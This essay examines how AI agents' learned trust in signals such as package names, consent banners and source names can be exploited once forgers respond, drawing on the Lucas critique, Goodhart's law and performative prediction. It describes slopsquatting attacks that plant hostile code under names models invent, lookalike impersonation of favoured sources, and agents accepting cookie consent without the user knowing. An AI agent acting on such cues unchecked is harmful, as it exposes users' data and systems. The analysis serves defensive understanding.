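# How the deployment of AI agents erodes the signals they learned to trust

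## What signals did agents learn to trust, and why were those signals reliable?

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions with tools, such as browsing, making purchases or installing software, with little human checking of each step. An agent can't see much of what matters to its choices, such as whether a piece of software is safe, whether a shop will deliver, or what a website does with a visitor's data. Like a person, it relies instead on outward features, such as a name, a web address or the look of a button. It learned what those features usually mean from text and web pages that people made for other people, when few agents were in use. Now that large numbers of agents act on these features, some people may find it worthwhile to produce them without the quality they usually indicate. If enough people do, the features will no longer be reliable signs of that quality.

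### Two cases

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to add calendar import to a program. Programmers rarely write such features from scratch. They usually install a package, a bundle of ready-made code, by name from a public registry such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. The agent writes a name that fits the usual pattern and runs the install command without checking that the package exists. If the name belongs to a suitable package, the work continues. If no package has that name, the agent has produced a package hallucination, a reference to a software package that does not exist, and the command fails. But a stranger may have registered the name and put hostile code behind it. That code can then run inside the agent's working environment, and *PackMonitor* (2026), a paper on preventing invented names, lists stolen data and damage to other software further down the line among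 the consequences. Having a human check each step may not help much. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts, though most of those prompts are probably for harmless commands.

Suppose a traveller asks a browsing agent for the cheapest train on Friday. The agent opens a booking site whose domain (the registered name within a web address) is well known. A box covers the page and asks for consent to cookies, small files that let the site and its advertisers recognise the browser later. The box has a large button to accept and a smaller link to settings. The agent cannot see what will happen to the data, but it has a task to finish, and on many similar pages the large button closed the box. It clicks "accept", the fares appear, and the traveller never learns that there was a choice.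 *Invisible Consent* (Saito, Kataiwa and colleagues, 2026) found that browsing agents tend to accept such requests, although the models in *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) refused a banner with blatantly predatory wording.

The package name and the banner may mislead an agent through an ordinary inference it draws from how they look. This differs from prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in a page or file as an instruction from its user. Neither the name nor the banner contains a command, so a filter that scans pages for hidden instructions would find nothing.

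### How a frequency becomes a habit

A language model learns by predicting what comes next in a passage. Training adjusts it to make the actual continuation more probable, so the model tends to produce what usually followed similar text in its training data. The install commands in tutorials and published code mostly name real packages, because people publish code that ran. The model therefore learns the pattern of package names thoroughly, but its training data contains few plausible names that don't belong to a real package.

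People tend to accept cookie banners. *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) reports a field experiment that randomised the banners and found that users accepted all cookies more than half the time, even when the design did not push them to. Most designs do push users to accept. *Senseful Consense* (2026) cites an analysis of the top 500 German websites in which 86% of those with a "reject" option used visual nudges towards acceptance. An agent that learned from people's clicks, or from its own success at tasks that a banner interrupted, would come to treat accepting as the normal way to get past a banner.

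Both habits could have arisen without anyone intending them. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to produce one of them and see how this could happen. The researchers trained three small open models to choose between two products, each labelled with the name of a made-up shop. The training always rewarded the product that better met the shopper's request. When one shop's name appeared on the better product in 80% of the training pairs, the models later chose that shop 70 to 75% of the time between products that met the request equally well. When the name appeared on the better product in half the pairs, they chose the shop close to 50% of the time, and at 20% they chose it 24 to 29% of the time. The models learned this preference from a correlation in the training data, and it persisted in a test where the shop's name did not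 indicate which product was better.

### What keeps a signal reliable

A signal is an observable feature, such as a name, banner or badge, from which a reader infers something it cannot see directly. Forging a signal means producing the feature without the quality it used to indicate. Judith Donath, who brought signalling theory from economics and biology to the study of online life, writes in *Signals in Social Supernets* (2007) that a signal is reliable when the burden of producing it deceptively outweighs the benefit.

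That condition can hold because the signal is hard to produce. Lifting a 500-pound weight is good evidence of strength, since a weak person cannot do it. Donath's *Identity and Deception in the Virtual Community*, an earlier essay on internet discussion groups, contrasts this with a T-shirt that declares its wearer a powerlifter. Anyone can wear the shirt, and if enough weak people do, it stops indicating strength. Signals this easy to fake survive partly because punishment deters cheating, and partly because they save everyone effort. An employer can read a CV in a minute and reserve the long interview for jobs where a liar could do real harm.

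The condition can also hold because the gain is low, even where forgery is easy. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) explains why most internet users come to no harm in a typical year, even though they ignore most security advice. An attack on the mass of users has to be profitable on average. Knowing a dog's name might open the occasional bank account, but finding out the names of a million dogs costs far more than the accounts would yield. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, writes the constraint as E[G] − C > 0, where E[G] is the average gain over all attempts, including failures, and C is the full cost, including the cost of finding victims and turning access into money. Finding victims is often the hard part. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in 20 tries, he must find a visible trait that is about 500 times as common among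 worthwhile targets as among everyone else.

Package names were reliable largely because attackers had little to gain by forging them. Registering a name costs almost nothing, and the attacker doesn't have to look for victims, because anyone who types the name gets the attacker's package. But while only people were typing names, most of the plausible, unclaimed ones weren't worth registering, because hardly anyone typed them. The exceptions were names that people typed by mistake in predictable ways. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) describes typosquatting, the registration of names one or two letters away from a popular package, as a practice more than a decade older than code written by language models, with thousands of recorded attacks on PyPI and npm. Slopsquatting applies the same logic to the mistakes of language models, by registering names that models are likely to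 invent.

The pre-agent equilibrium is the stable mix of honest and forged signals that held while readers were mostly people. Donath notes that biologists know of stable systems of deception, in which cheats stay rare enough for the signal to remain informative. Some web signals were less reliable than that. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026) cites a study of 97,000 EU websites in which 65.4% of sites with a "reject" option still placed analytics or advertising cookies after a visitor had refused them. Anyone arguing that agents have made consent banners less trustworthy has to start from that baseline.

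Whether most readers are still people depends on what one counts. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare put bots at 57.5% of web page requests in June 2026, while the security firm Thales dates the point when bots overtook people to 2023. No single company sees the whole web. Not all bots are agents, either. In one security firm's figures, crawlers that collect training data still made up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic, although traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms had grown by 7,851% in a year.

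### Which sources models favour

The source of a piece of information is among the oldest signals of its quality, and models respond to it strongly. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested the preferences of 12 models from six providers among news outlets, research venues and online shops. In the direct test, the researchers named two sources and asked the model which was better. In the indirect test, they showed the model two items with the same meaning but different sources and asked which item was better, controlling for order. A model that judged by content alone would pick each source about equally often.

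The larger models had strong preferences among sources and ranked them similarly. Given three articles on each of 3,855 news events, most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets over right-leaning ones. Swapping the outlets' names between the articles shifted their choices towards the articles that now carried the favoured names. Telling the models to disregard the outlet had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference. Some of the models' preferences were sensible. They chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health and 19% of the time for papers on computer vision, which is roughly what a knowledgeable person would want.

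The preferences mostly held when a source was identified by something other than its name, such as its web address or social media handle, as long as the new form resembled the name. When it didn't, the preferences could weaken sharply. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time by name but only 53% of the time by its X handle, @apfactcheck. Khan and colleagues see a risk of impersonation, since a model that recognises a source by a similar name may also accept an impostor with a similar name.

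Credentials had less consistent effects. The researchers replaced the names of sources with facts about them and checked whether models favoured the stronger record. Models consistently favoured research venues with a higher H5-index, the largest number h such that a venue has h papers from the past five years with at least h citations each. Follower counts had no consistent effect. GPT-4.1-Mini appeared to favour outlets with fewer followers in the direct test and outlets with more followers when it chose between articles. Models also responded differently to an outlet's age and its founding year, although the two give the same information. Because credentials replaced names in these tests, the results show how models respond to credentials but not how much of a famous name's influence comes from its record. Khan and colleagues did not trace the causes. They tested whether the rankings could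 be explained by how often an outlet's name occurs near the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large collections of training text, and found that they could not.

Those experiments mostly tested small models on items the researchers supplied. Song and colleagues tested 12 mostly newer models on live web search, using 4,822 requests for products, hotels and research papers. Among results that met the same requirements and appeared in the same position on the list, all 12 models favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target, a similar retailer. Ten favoured Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia. Some agents even chose a worse item from a source they favoured. When one of two items met one fewer requirement and the agent chose only one, the median rate of choosing the worse item was 68% if it came from a favoured source and the better item came from a disfavoured one. The rate was 2%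 if the sources were reversed. Hiding the sources weakened the preference, and showing only the web address restored more than 80% of the lost preference in nine of the 11 models compared. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that when facts conflict, models similarly favour the claim with a named source, or the one from the more popular source if both sources are named.

Song and colleagues also found that sources whose items meet requests well tend to score higher, so the preference for them is partly justified. Anyone who can pass as a preferred source can also profit from it. An exact domain is hard to take over because its owner controls it, but a similar-looking name is cheap to get. Neither team looked for people exploiting the preference, so their results show only that it could be exploited.

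### Error, drift and response

An agent can misjudge a signal even when nobody has changed their behavior in response to agents, because the model may have been wrong from the start. It might invent a package name that nobody has ever registered, or treat a small following as a mark of quality. In these cases the world has not changed since training, and better training could in principle fix the error.

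The world may also change for reasons unrelated to the model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026), a review of research on predictions that affect what they predict, calls such changes exogenous and gives the example of a hospital whose patients grow older on average. Donath's essay describes a case from the early internet. An address at an oceanographic institute once meant that the writer was probably a researcher. Nobody forged an address, but it became a less reliable sign of a researcher once support staff got accounts too.

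The world may also change because people use the model. Fybish and Susnjak imagine a hospital that offers extra follow-up care to patients whom a model rates as high-risk. Patients who learn of this may exaggerate their symptoms at discharge, which makes reported symptoms a worse guide to their health. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) calls this performative drift, distinguishes it from intrinsic drift, which has other sources, and points out that one system can undergo both at once. Intrinsic drift would have happened even if nobody had deployed the model, while performative drift would not.

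Only this last kind of change counts as agents eroding a signal, and it is harder to prove than error. A high rate of invented package names shows that models make mistakes. A hostile package in a registry shows that someone is attacking, but the attacker may be targeting people who mistype package names. The package counts as erosion only if someone registered its name because models invent it.

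## Why can a learned regularity fail once people respond to its use?

Economists faced a version of this problem long before AI agents existed. By the 1970s, they had fitted large statistical models of whole economies to past data, and the models forecast the next few quarters well. Advisers also used them for the harder task of predicting the effects of untried policies. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that accurate short-term forecasts were no evidence that these policy predictions were reliable. His argument, now called the Lucas critique, is that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people adjust to the change.

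### What an estimated relationship contains

In the standard approach, next year's output and prices depended on this year's, on policy, on chance, and on numbers estimated from past data, such as the share of extra income that households spend. To evaluate a policy such as a new tax rate, an economist put it into the equations without changing the estimated numbers.

Lucas objected that the numbers estimated in an economic model summarise people's decisions. Households base their spending partly on what they expect to earn, and firms base their investment partly on the tax they expect to pay. Sensible expectations depend on the policy in force. In Lucas's notation, the estimated numbers θ are a function of λ, the numbers that describe the policy rule, so changing the policy also changes θ. An economist who holds θ fixed is assuming that people's expectations will stay the same, even though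 what they are trying to forecast has changed.

More data from the old period would not solve this. It would only give a more precise estimate of the old θ.

### The Phillips curve

Lucas's best-known example is the Phillips curve, the tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Many economic models implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. Lucas described a simple economy in which the tendency exists but the government cannot use it this way.

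Each supplier in this economy sees the price of its own product but not the general level of prices. If its price goes up, customers may want more of that product in particular, and it should produce more. Or all prices may be going up together, and it has no reason to change anything. The supplier can't tell which, so it assumes a bit of both and produces a little more. Added up across all suppliers, this gives

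output above normal = wβ × (actual inflation − expected inflation).

Here β is how strongly suppliers respond to a price rise they believe is specific to their product. The weight w is the share of a price surprise that they attribute to their own market. It equals τ²/(σ² + τ²), where τ² measures how much prices vary between markets and σ² measures how unpredictable the general price level is.

In an invented example, β is 1 and τ² equals σ², so w is one half. Inflation has averaged 2% for years, and everyone expects 2%. Output is 1% above normal in a year when inflation is 4%, and 1% below normal when it is 0%. An economist who plots these years finds that each extra point of inflation consistently comes with an extra half point of output. The government then raises average inflation to 6%, expecting output to stay 2% above normal. Once people expect 6%, the term in brackets is zero on average,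 and output returns to normal. If the new policy also makes inflation more erratic, so that σ² is three times τ², w falls to a quarter and even surprise inflation has half its former effect.

The economist read the data correctly. The relationship held as long as people expected 2%, and the policy based on it changed that expectation.

### From economic policy to AI agents

An AI agent that accepts a plausible package name is in a similar position to the economist with the chart. The link it learned between plausible names and real packages summarises choices that many people made when the readers were human, including potential attackers' choice not to bother registering most names.

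| In Lucas's argument | With AI agents |
|---|---|
| The policy in force when the data accumulated | People read the names, banners and badges |
| The new policy | Agents act on them at scale |
| The relationship estimated from the data | The learned link between a signal and the quality it indicates |
| The people and firms whose decisions produced the data | Publishers, site owners and forgers, who decide whether to produce the signal |
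| The change in their decisions | More people forge the signal because agents respond to it |

The analogy is loose in several ways. Lucas built his examples on rational expectations, the assumption that people's forecasts match the true probabilities. He denied that this gives people "unnatural powers" to see at once what a government is doing. He claimed that outsiders can predict people's responses only when both understand the policy in the same way. Forgers need much less understanding than that, because they can try several things and repeat whatever works.

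The argument requires only that people eventually stop making the same systematic error. The economist Charles Goodhart, in *Whither Now?* (1997), accepted that they do, but thought it ridiculous to suppose that everyone knows the true model of the economy. He added that people learn less from mistakes than from the ideas and behaviour of others. If that holds for forgers, one visible success could bring many imitators. People can also adjust by trial and error. In one simulation in *ADAGE* (Evans, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025), households learned this way how much to work and save under whatever tax rates a simulated government set, without preprogrammed responses. When people learn like this, the direction of their response is fairly easy to predict, but its timing and exact form are not.

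Forgers also have an advantage over the households in Lucas's economy, who have to infer a government's policy from what it does. Anyone with access to a public model can ask it the same question many times and see which answers recur. Lucas favoured announced rules because they make people's responses easier to forecast. Forgers who know the rule for reading signals also know what to imitate, but they still have to guess what the imitation will earn because they don't know how many agents will encounter it.

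A forger profits only if the reader is deceived, whereas the people in Lucas's examples are not trying to mislead anyone. When suppliers in the Phillips curve economy stop mistaking general inflation for higher demand for their own goods, the economist's forecast fails as a side effect.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart had described something closer to this in 1975, while he was an adviser at the Bank of England. His paper, *Problems of Monetary Management*, concerned the trouble the British authorities had with a new approach to monetary policy they adopted in 1971. It contains what is now called Goodhart's law: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In the more popular version, a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry by Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, attributes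 that version to Strathern, writing in 1997, rather than to Goodhart.

*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) illustrates the original law with wedding rings. Suppose ring sales reliably predict births a year or so later, and a government that wants fewer births restricts the sale of rings. Couples will marry without rings, or have children without marrying, and ring sales will stop predicting births. The relationship was real, but it depended on nobody having a reason to avoid buying rings.

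Steele thinks the two arguments are very similar but finds Goodhart's more pessimistic, and suspects that Goodhart overstated it for effect. Goodhart said that regularities tend to collapse, while Lucas thought forecasters could continue by modelling people's reactions as well as their past behaviour. In Lucas's argument, a relationship estimated under one policy fails when the policy changes, whereas in Goodhart's, using the relationship is itself the change, as it is when an agent acts on a signal. The term "Goodhart's law" has since widened, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) applies it to several ways in which pushing a metric too far can do harm.

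*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) expresses Goodhart's law mathematically. A statistician fits a predictive model to honest historical data and publishes it. The people it scores can then alter their features at a cost, and each chooses the change that maximises the gain in score minus that cost. In the simplest case, if the model gives a feature the weight b and faking an amount a costs (c/2)a², the best amount to fake is b/c, which raises the score by b²/c. Doubling the weight therefore doubles the faking and quadruples the resulting error in the score. Other things equal, people have most reason to fake the features that were most useful for prediction in the honest data.

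The signal doesn't have to collapse, though. If faking is equally hard for everyone, everyone's score goes up by the same amount. A statistician who knows how hard it is can subtract that amount and predict as well as before. People still have to spend effort or money on faking, because anyone who stopped would get too low a score. If the difficulty depends on the percentage by which people alter a feature, the statistician has to reduce that feature's weight instead.

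No single correction works when some people can fake a feature more easily than others. Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik studied this case in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019). The more a decision depends on a feature, the more people manipulate it, and the less informative it becomes. Package names and shop badges look more like this case, because honest publishers have little reason to fake anything and forgers vary in skill.

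Hennessy and Goodhart also found that standard cross-validation, which fits a model to part of the data and tests it on the rest, does not detect the error. Both parts date from before anyone had a reason to respond to the model, so the test can't show what happens afterwards. The same would apply to an agent tested only on saved web pages from before agents were common.

### When is a signal worth forging?

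Michael Spence's model of hiring gives a threshold at which a signal fails, which neither Lucas nor Goodhart does. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how an employer can learn anything about applicants from their education when they choose how much to get. His answer was that education must require less money, time or effort from productive applicants than from unproductive ones.

In Spence's example, some applicants are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. An amount y of education costs the less productive group y and the more productive group y/2, and it makes nobody more productive. The employer believes that applicants with at least y* of education are worth 2 and the rest are worth 1, and pays them accordingly. Reaching y* therefore raises an applicant's pay by 1. If y* is between 1 and 2, reaching it costs the less productive group more than 1 and the more productive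 group less than 1, so only the more productive group gets the education. The employer then finds that everyone with the education is worth 2 and has no reason to change the belief, which Spence calls self-confirming.

More readers can make a signal worth forging by raising the reward for sending it. To illustrate with different numbers, suppose a signal costs an honest sender 1 and a forger 4. If the reward is 3, an honest sender gains 2 and a forger would lose 1, so only honest senders use it. Now suppose that agents start reading the signal too, and the reward doubles to 6. Forging still costs 4, but a forger now gains 2 and an honest sender gains 5, so both send the signal and it no longer separates them.

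The effect of forgery depends on whether readers adjust to it. Employers in Spence's model do, because they see how the people they hired turn out. If readers in the illustration cut the reward in proportion to the share of senders who are honest, forgers will keep joining until that share falls to two thirds, because 6 × 2/3 = 4 and forging then only breaks even. The signal becomes less reliable but is still useful. An agent that keeps acting on what it learned in training will keep the reward at 6 until someone retrains or corrects it, or until forgers have to compete for the same readers.

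Package names never met Spence's condition, since registering one is nearly free for everyone. Spence noted in a footnote that people may leave a feature alone even when they could manipulate it, because doing so would cost far more than they would gain. His example was home ownership as a sign of creditworthiness, since hardly anyone would buy a house just to get a loan. Unclaimed package names were safe for a similar reason, but they are so easy to register that even a small rise in the gain can make forgery worthwhile.

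More observers can also make a signal worse for those who already used it. Frankel and Kartik's *Muddled Information* (2019) models people who differ in how they would naturally act and in how easily they can game a signal. As the stakes rise, their actions reveal more about their skill at gaming and less about what they would have done anyway. Additional observers raise the stakes, so they can leave existing observers less informed. If agents make it profitable to forge package names, programmers who choose packages by name will also run into the forgeries.

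### Doubts about size, scope and speed

Economists have disagreed about how much the Lucas critique matters in practice. Lucas's calculations suggested large effects. He considered an investment tax credit that is typically available for one year and then withdrawn for five. Firms hurry to use a credit they expect to lose, and in his model it raised investment about 4.5 times as much as the standard method implied, because that method treated every tax change as permanent. But the model assumed that firms know how often the credit comes and goes, and Lucas thought more realistic assumptions about delays would probably reduce the figure. Keynesian economists tried to test for the effects of policy changes. They doubted that the critique explained why inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s, and generally looked for other explanations. Lucas accepted that estimated relationships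 also drift for other reasons, such as new technology.

These doubts apply to agents too. A learned link could fail in this way, but how far any particular link has failed has to be measured. One reason to expect stronger effects than in macroeconomics is that a single attacker who registers a package name can affect every agent that tries to install it. National statistics, by contrast, add up the decisions of millions of households, most of which may hardly react to a new policy.

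Some regularities don't depend on how people respond. In Lucas's version of the Phillips curve, the parameter β reflects people's tastes and practical matters such as how well goods can be stored, and he expected it to be fairly stable. Some of the facts that agents rely on are also stable. For example, an attempt to install a package that does not exist will fail however many agents try it. The critique therefore gives no reason to distrust everything a model learned before agents were common. It applies where someone can choose to produce a signal without having the quality it is meant to indicate. Even a signal that is hard to forge may indicate less than a reader infers. Control of a shop's web address, for example, shows who runs the site but not whether the goods will arrive.

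People may also be slow to respond. Lucas thought that they adapt slowly in most cases, and he believed this partly explained why models that economists kept updating did well at short-term forecasts. If forgers are equally slow, developers might have time to correct their agents. But Lucas gave economists two reasons not to take comfort in slow adaptation. First, some responses are immediate. When a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, households at once start spending a larger share of their after-tax income. Second, slow responses also do harm, which people who look only a few quarters ahead tend to overlook. The Phillips curves of his day roughly predicted the first phase of the inflation then under way, but not how that inflation would later shift the curves for the worse. An agent could likewise do well for months after its release only because forgers had not yet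 caught up.

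## How does the theory of performative prediction describe the loop?

The Lucas critique explains why a learned link can fail once people respond to its use, but not how far it will fail or what happens when developers retrain the model on newer data. Performative prediction, the study of predictive models whose deployment changes the data they later receive, treats both questions mathematically. The field dates from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which gives the example of a bank that charges more interest to applicants whom a model rates as likely to default. The higher interest makes them more likely to default, so the prediction helps to fulfil itself. A survey also titled *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes the opposite case, in which a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, and drivers switch to it and fill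 it. An agent's trust in a signal resembles the traffic forecast if it attracts forgers, who make the signal less reliable.

### The distribution map

Machine learning developers usually assume that data come from one fixed distribution, which specifies what cases occur and how often. They look for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss, or penalty for error, on that distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed distribution with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. For package names, D(θ) would describe the mix of honest and hostile packages that agents meet once that model is in use.

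The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

Here Z is a single case and ℓ is the loss. Because θ appears in both the loss and the distribution, changing the model changes both its predictions and the cases it has to predict. A model is performatively optimal if no other available model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data its deployment produces, so retraining on that data would return the same model.

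A stable model need not be optimal. No other model does better on the data that it produces, but a different model might do better on the data that its own deployment would produce. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a model predicts the toss of a biased coin, and the prediction shifts the coin's bias in the same direction. If the model gives heads a probability of 0.5 + θ, the true probability becomes 0.7 + 0.2θ. The stable model has θ = 0.25, since both probabilities are then 0.75. But a model with θ = 0.33 has a slightly lower average squared error (0.183 instead of 0.188). It overstates the chance of heads, predicting 0.83 when the true probability is 0.77, but it also makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing error by changing the data "steering", and call fitting the data as they are "learning". They compare stable models to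 echo chambers, because the data that such a model produces never contradict it, even if a better model exists.

### A signal that loses reliability as models trust it

An invented example shows how retraining can play out. A model puts weight θ on a signal whose reliability, the share of cases in which it is honest, is 0.9 − εθ, or zero if that value is negative. The signal would be 90% reliable if no model used it, and ε measures how strongly forgers respond to this weight. Each retraining sets θ to the last observed reliability.

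| Version of the model | Weight if ε = 0.5 | Weight if ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.675 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.5625 | 0 |
| Eventually | 0.6 | Alternates between 0.9 and 0 |

When ε is 0.5, the first model's weight on the signal attracts enough forgers to halve the signal's reliability, from 0.9 to 0.45. The second model puts less weight on the signal, so some forgers give up and reliability recovers to 0.675. Each change is half the size of the one before, and both the weight and the reliability settle at 0.6. The model then weights the signal correctly, but the signal remains a third less reliable than it was at first.

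When ε is 1.2, the first model relies on the signal so heavily that forgery becomes common and the signal becomes worthless. The second model gives it no weight, so the forgers leave and the signal becomes reliable again. The third model then relies on it fully. A weight of about 0.41 would be stable, but retraining moves the weight away from it. Starting from 0.4, the weight would go to 0.42, then 0.396, then 0.425, with the swings growing each time.

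### When does retraining settle?

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives a condition under which retraining converges on a stable model. It uses three quantities:

- The distribution map is ε-sensitive if changing the parameters by some distance moves the distribution by at most ε times that distance. The movement is measured by the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other.
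- The loss is γ-strongly convex if, as a function of the parameters, it curves upwards everywhere at least as much as a bowl of curvature γ. It then has a single, well-defined minimum.
- The loss is β-smooth if its slope changes by at most β times any change in the data or the parameters, so that small changes in the data cannot tilt the bowl very much.

Each round of retraining sets θₜ₊₁ to the model that minimises the average loss on D(θₜ), the data that the previous model produced. If ε < γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model from any starting point, and each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. This is because a change in the model shifts the data, which in turn changes the best model by at most εβ/γ times the original change. The condition ε < γ/β puts this factor below one, so each correction is smaller than the last.

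In the signal example, squared error makes γ and β equal, so the threshold for ε is 1. When ε is 0.5, the factor is also 0.5, so each change was half the previous one. Perdomo and colleagues also show that the distance between a stable model and an optimal one is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. The two are therefore close if people hardly respond to the model.

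The theorem gives no guarantee once ε reaches γ/β, and Perdomo and colleagues construct cases in which retraining then never settles. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that there is probably no efficient way to find a stable model in general, even with procedures other than retraining. Just beyond the threshold, finding even an approximately stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary game, which is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. This holds even when the loss is quadratic and the data shift in proportion to the parameters. The difficulty arises when a model relies on many signals and the weight it gives one affects the others. With a single signal, the stable weight can be found in one line of algebra.

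Another option is to make the model more cautious by penalizing large predictions. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, adds such a penalty, δ, and proves that, with squared loss and a proportional response, retraining settles whenever the strength of the response, ε, is below 1 + δ. With δ = 1, each new model in the example would give the signal half the weight its observed reliability warrants. Even with ε = 1.2, the weights would run 0.9, 0, 0.45, 0.18, 0.342 and eventually settle at about 0.28. The signal would then be 56% reliable, so the model would trust it less than its reliability warranted. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that adding such penalties can eliminate the stable models worth finding.

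### When the people being judged can change their features

The distribution map does not specify why the data change. Strategic classification covers the case in which people spend money or effort to change their features so that a model gives them a better result. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the finding that students from homes with more books tend to do better at school. If a school selected students by the number of books in their homes, parents could fill an attic with unread books.

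"Strategic Classification" describes a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting the Contestant, who may then change their features. Acceptance is worth 1 to the Contestant and rejection −1, and any change subtracts from that payoff. The Contestant therefore makes a change only if it gains acceptance and subtracts less than 2. The Jury scores a point when its decision matches the truth about the Contestant's original features, because buying books does not make anyone a better student, nor does giving a hostile package a plausible name make it safe.

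If the cost of reaching a set of features does not depend on the route taken, the Jury can efficiently find a rule that is nearly the best possible. For some other kinds of cost, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so an efficient method probably does not exist. Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Spammers can easily change some features of a message, but removing a link to malware defeats the message's purpose. The method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the assumed costs were partly wrong. However, it depends on some features being hard to change, so a name that costs almost nothing to register is of very little use to the Jury.

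Perdomo and colleagues treat strategic classification as a special case of performative prediction. They simulated it with 18,357 records from a credit-scoring dataset. Applicants could change three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, and a bank retrained its model after each response. ε measured how easy the changes were to make. Retraining settled within a few rounds when changes were hard and diverged when they were very easy. Of the settings tested, only ε = 0.01 was low enough for the theorem to guarantee convergence, but retraining also converged at a higher ε. The simulation suggests that, other things equal, retraining is more likely to diverge when a signal is easier to forge, because ε is larger.

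### Systems that undermine their own success

An agent takes actions as well as making predictions, and several kinds of people and systems may respond to it. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) extend performative prediction in this direction in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*. This is a position paper, which argues that developers build AI systems as if the rest of the world would not react to them. It defines three terms:

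- **Endogenous non-stationarity** is a change in the environment, or in the rewards it offers, that occurs because others adapt to the deployed system.
- **The train-test-deploy gap** is the difference between a system's performance on historical data and its performance once others have responded.
- **The self-undermining property** holds when the adjustment that most improves a system's performance on historical data makes its performance in deployment worse.

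The earlier signal, with ε = 0.5, illustrates all three. Suppose θ is now the share of occasions on which an agent acts on the signal, and the agent gains 1 when it acts on an honest signal and loses 1 when it acts on a forged one. On historical data, where the signal is 90% reliable, the agent's average payoff per occasion is 0.8θ. Once forgers respond, it is θ(0.8 − θ).

| Share of occasions on which the agent acts | Payoff on historical data | Payoff in deployment | Gap |
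|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | −0.09 | 0.81 |

The forgers' response is the endogenous non-stationarity, meaning a change in the data that the agent itself causes. On historical data, acting on the signal more often always looks better. In deployment, it improves results only until θ reaches 0.4, and then makes them worse. Retraining that sets θ to the signal's observed reliability would settle at 0.6, which is stable but performs worse than 0.4.

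Appendix A of the paper contains a proposition about when the self-undermining property holds, with a sketch of a proof. The sketch separates the direct effect of an adjustment, if nobody else changes, from its indirect effect through other people's responses. It assumes that the direct effect is positive, and that the responses vary smoothly, harm the system and are sufficiently large, so the harm outweighs the benefit. The algebra works if large responses also move in the harmful direction, which their size alone does not ensure. But the assumptions already contain most of the conclusion. The proposition identifies conditions under which a system would undermine itself, without showing that they are common.

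Trivedi and colleagues argue for broader claims without proving them. They expect faster adaptation when systems exploit old patterns more aggressively, and sharper shifts when systems are more capable. They also warn that deployment could tip a society from one self-sustaining pattern of behaviour into a worse one, and argue that predicting other people's responses better would not close the gap. Their evidence comes from examples in other fields, such as pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high without explicit agreement. None concerns forged package names or misleading banners.

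### How well does the theory fit language-model agents?

The original theorem does not apply directly to language models, because their loss is not convex in their parameters. Convexity matters more here than in ordinary machine learning. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a loss that is convex but not strongly convex, in which retraining alternates between 1 and −1 forever, however weakly the data respond to the model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026), a survey of the field, describes a later result by Li and Wai that covers smooth, non-convex losses. For these losses, training reaches a model whose performance on the data it produces would barely improve with small adjustments, although a very different model might do better.

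*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) lets the data distribution depend on a model's predictions instead of its parameters. The loss then only has to be strongly convex in the predictions, which is a much easier condition for neural networks to meet. This assumption is also more realistic for forgers, who can see which package names a model produces but usually can't see its parameters. However, the result still assumes that each retraining finds the best available network, which nobody can guarantee for a large language model.

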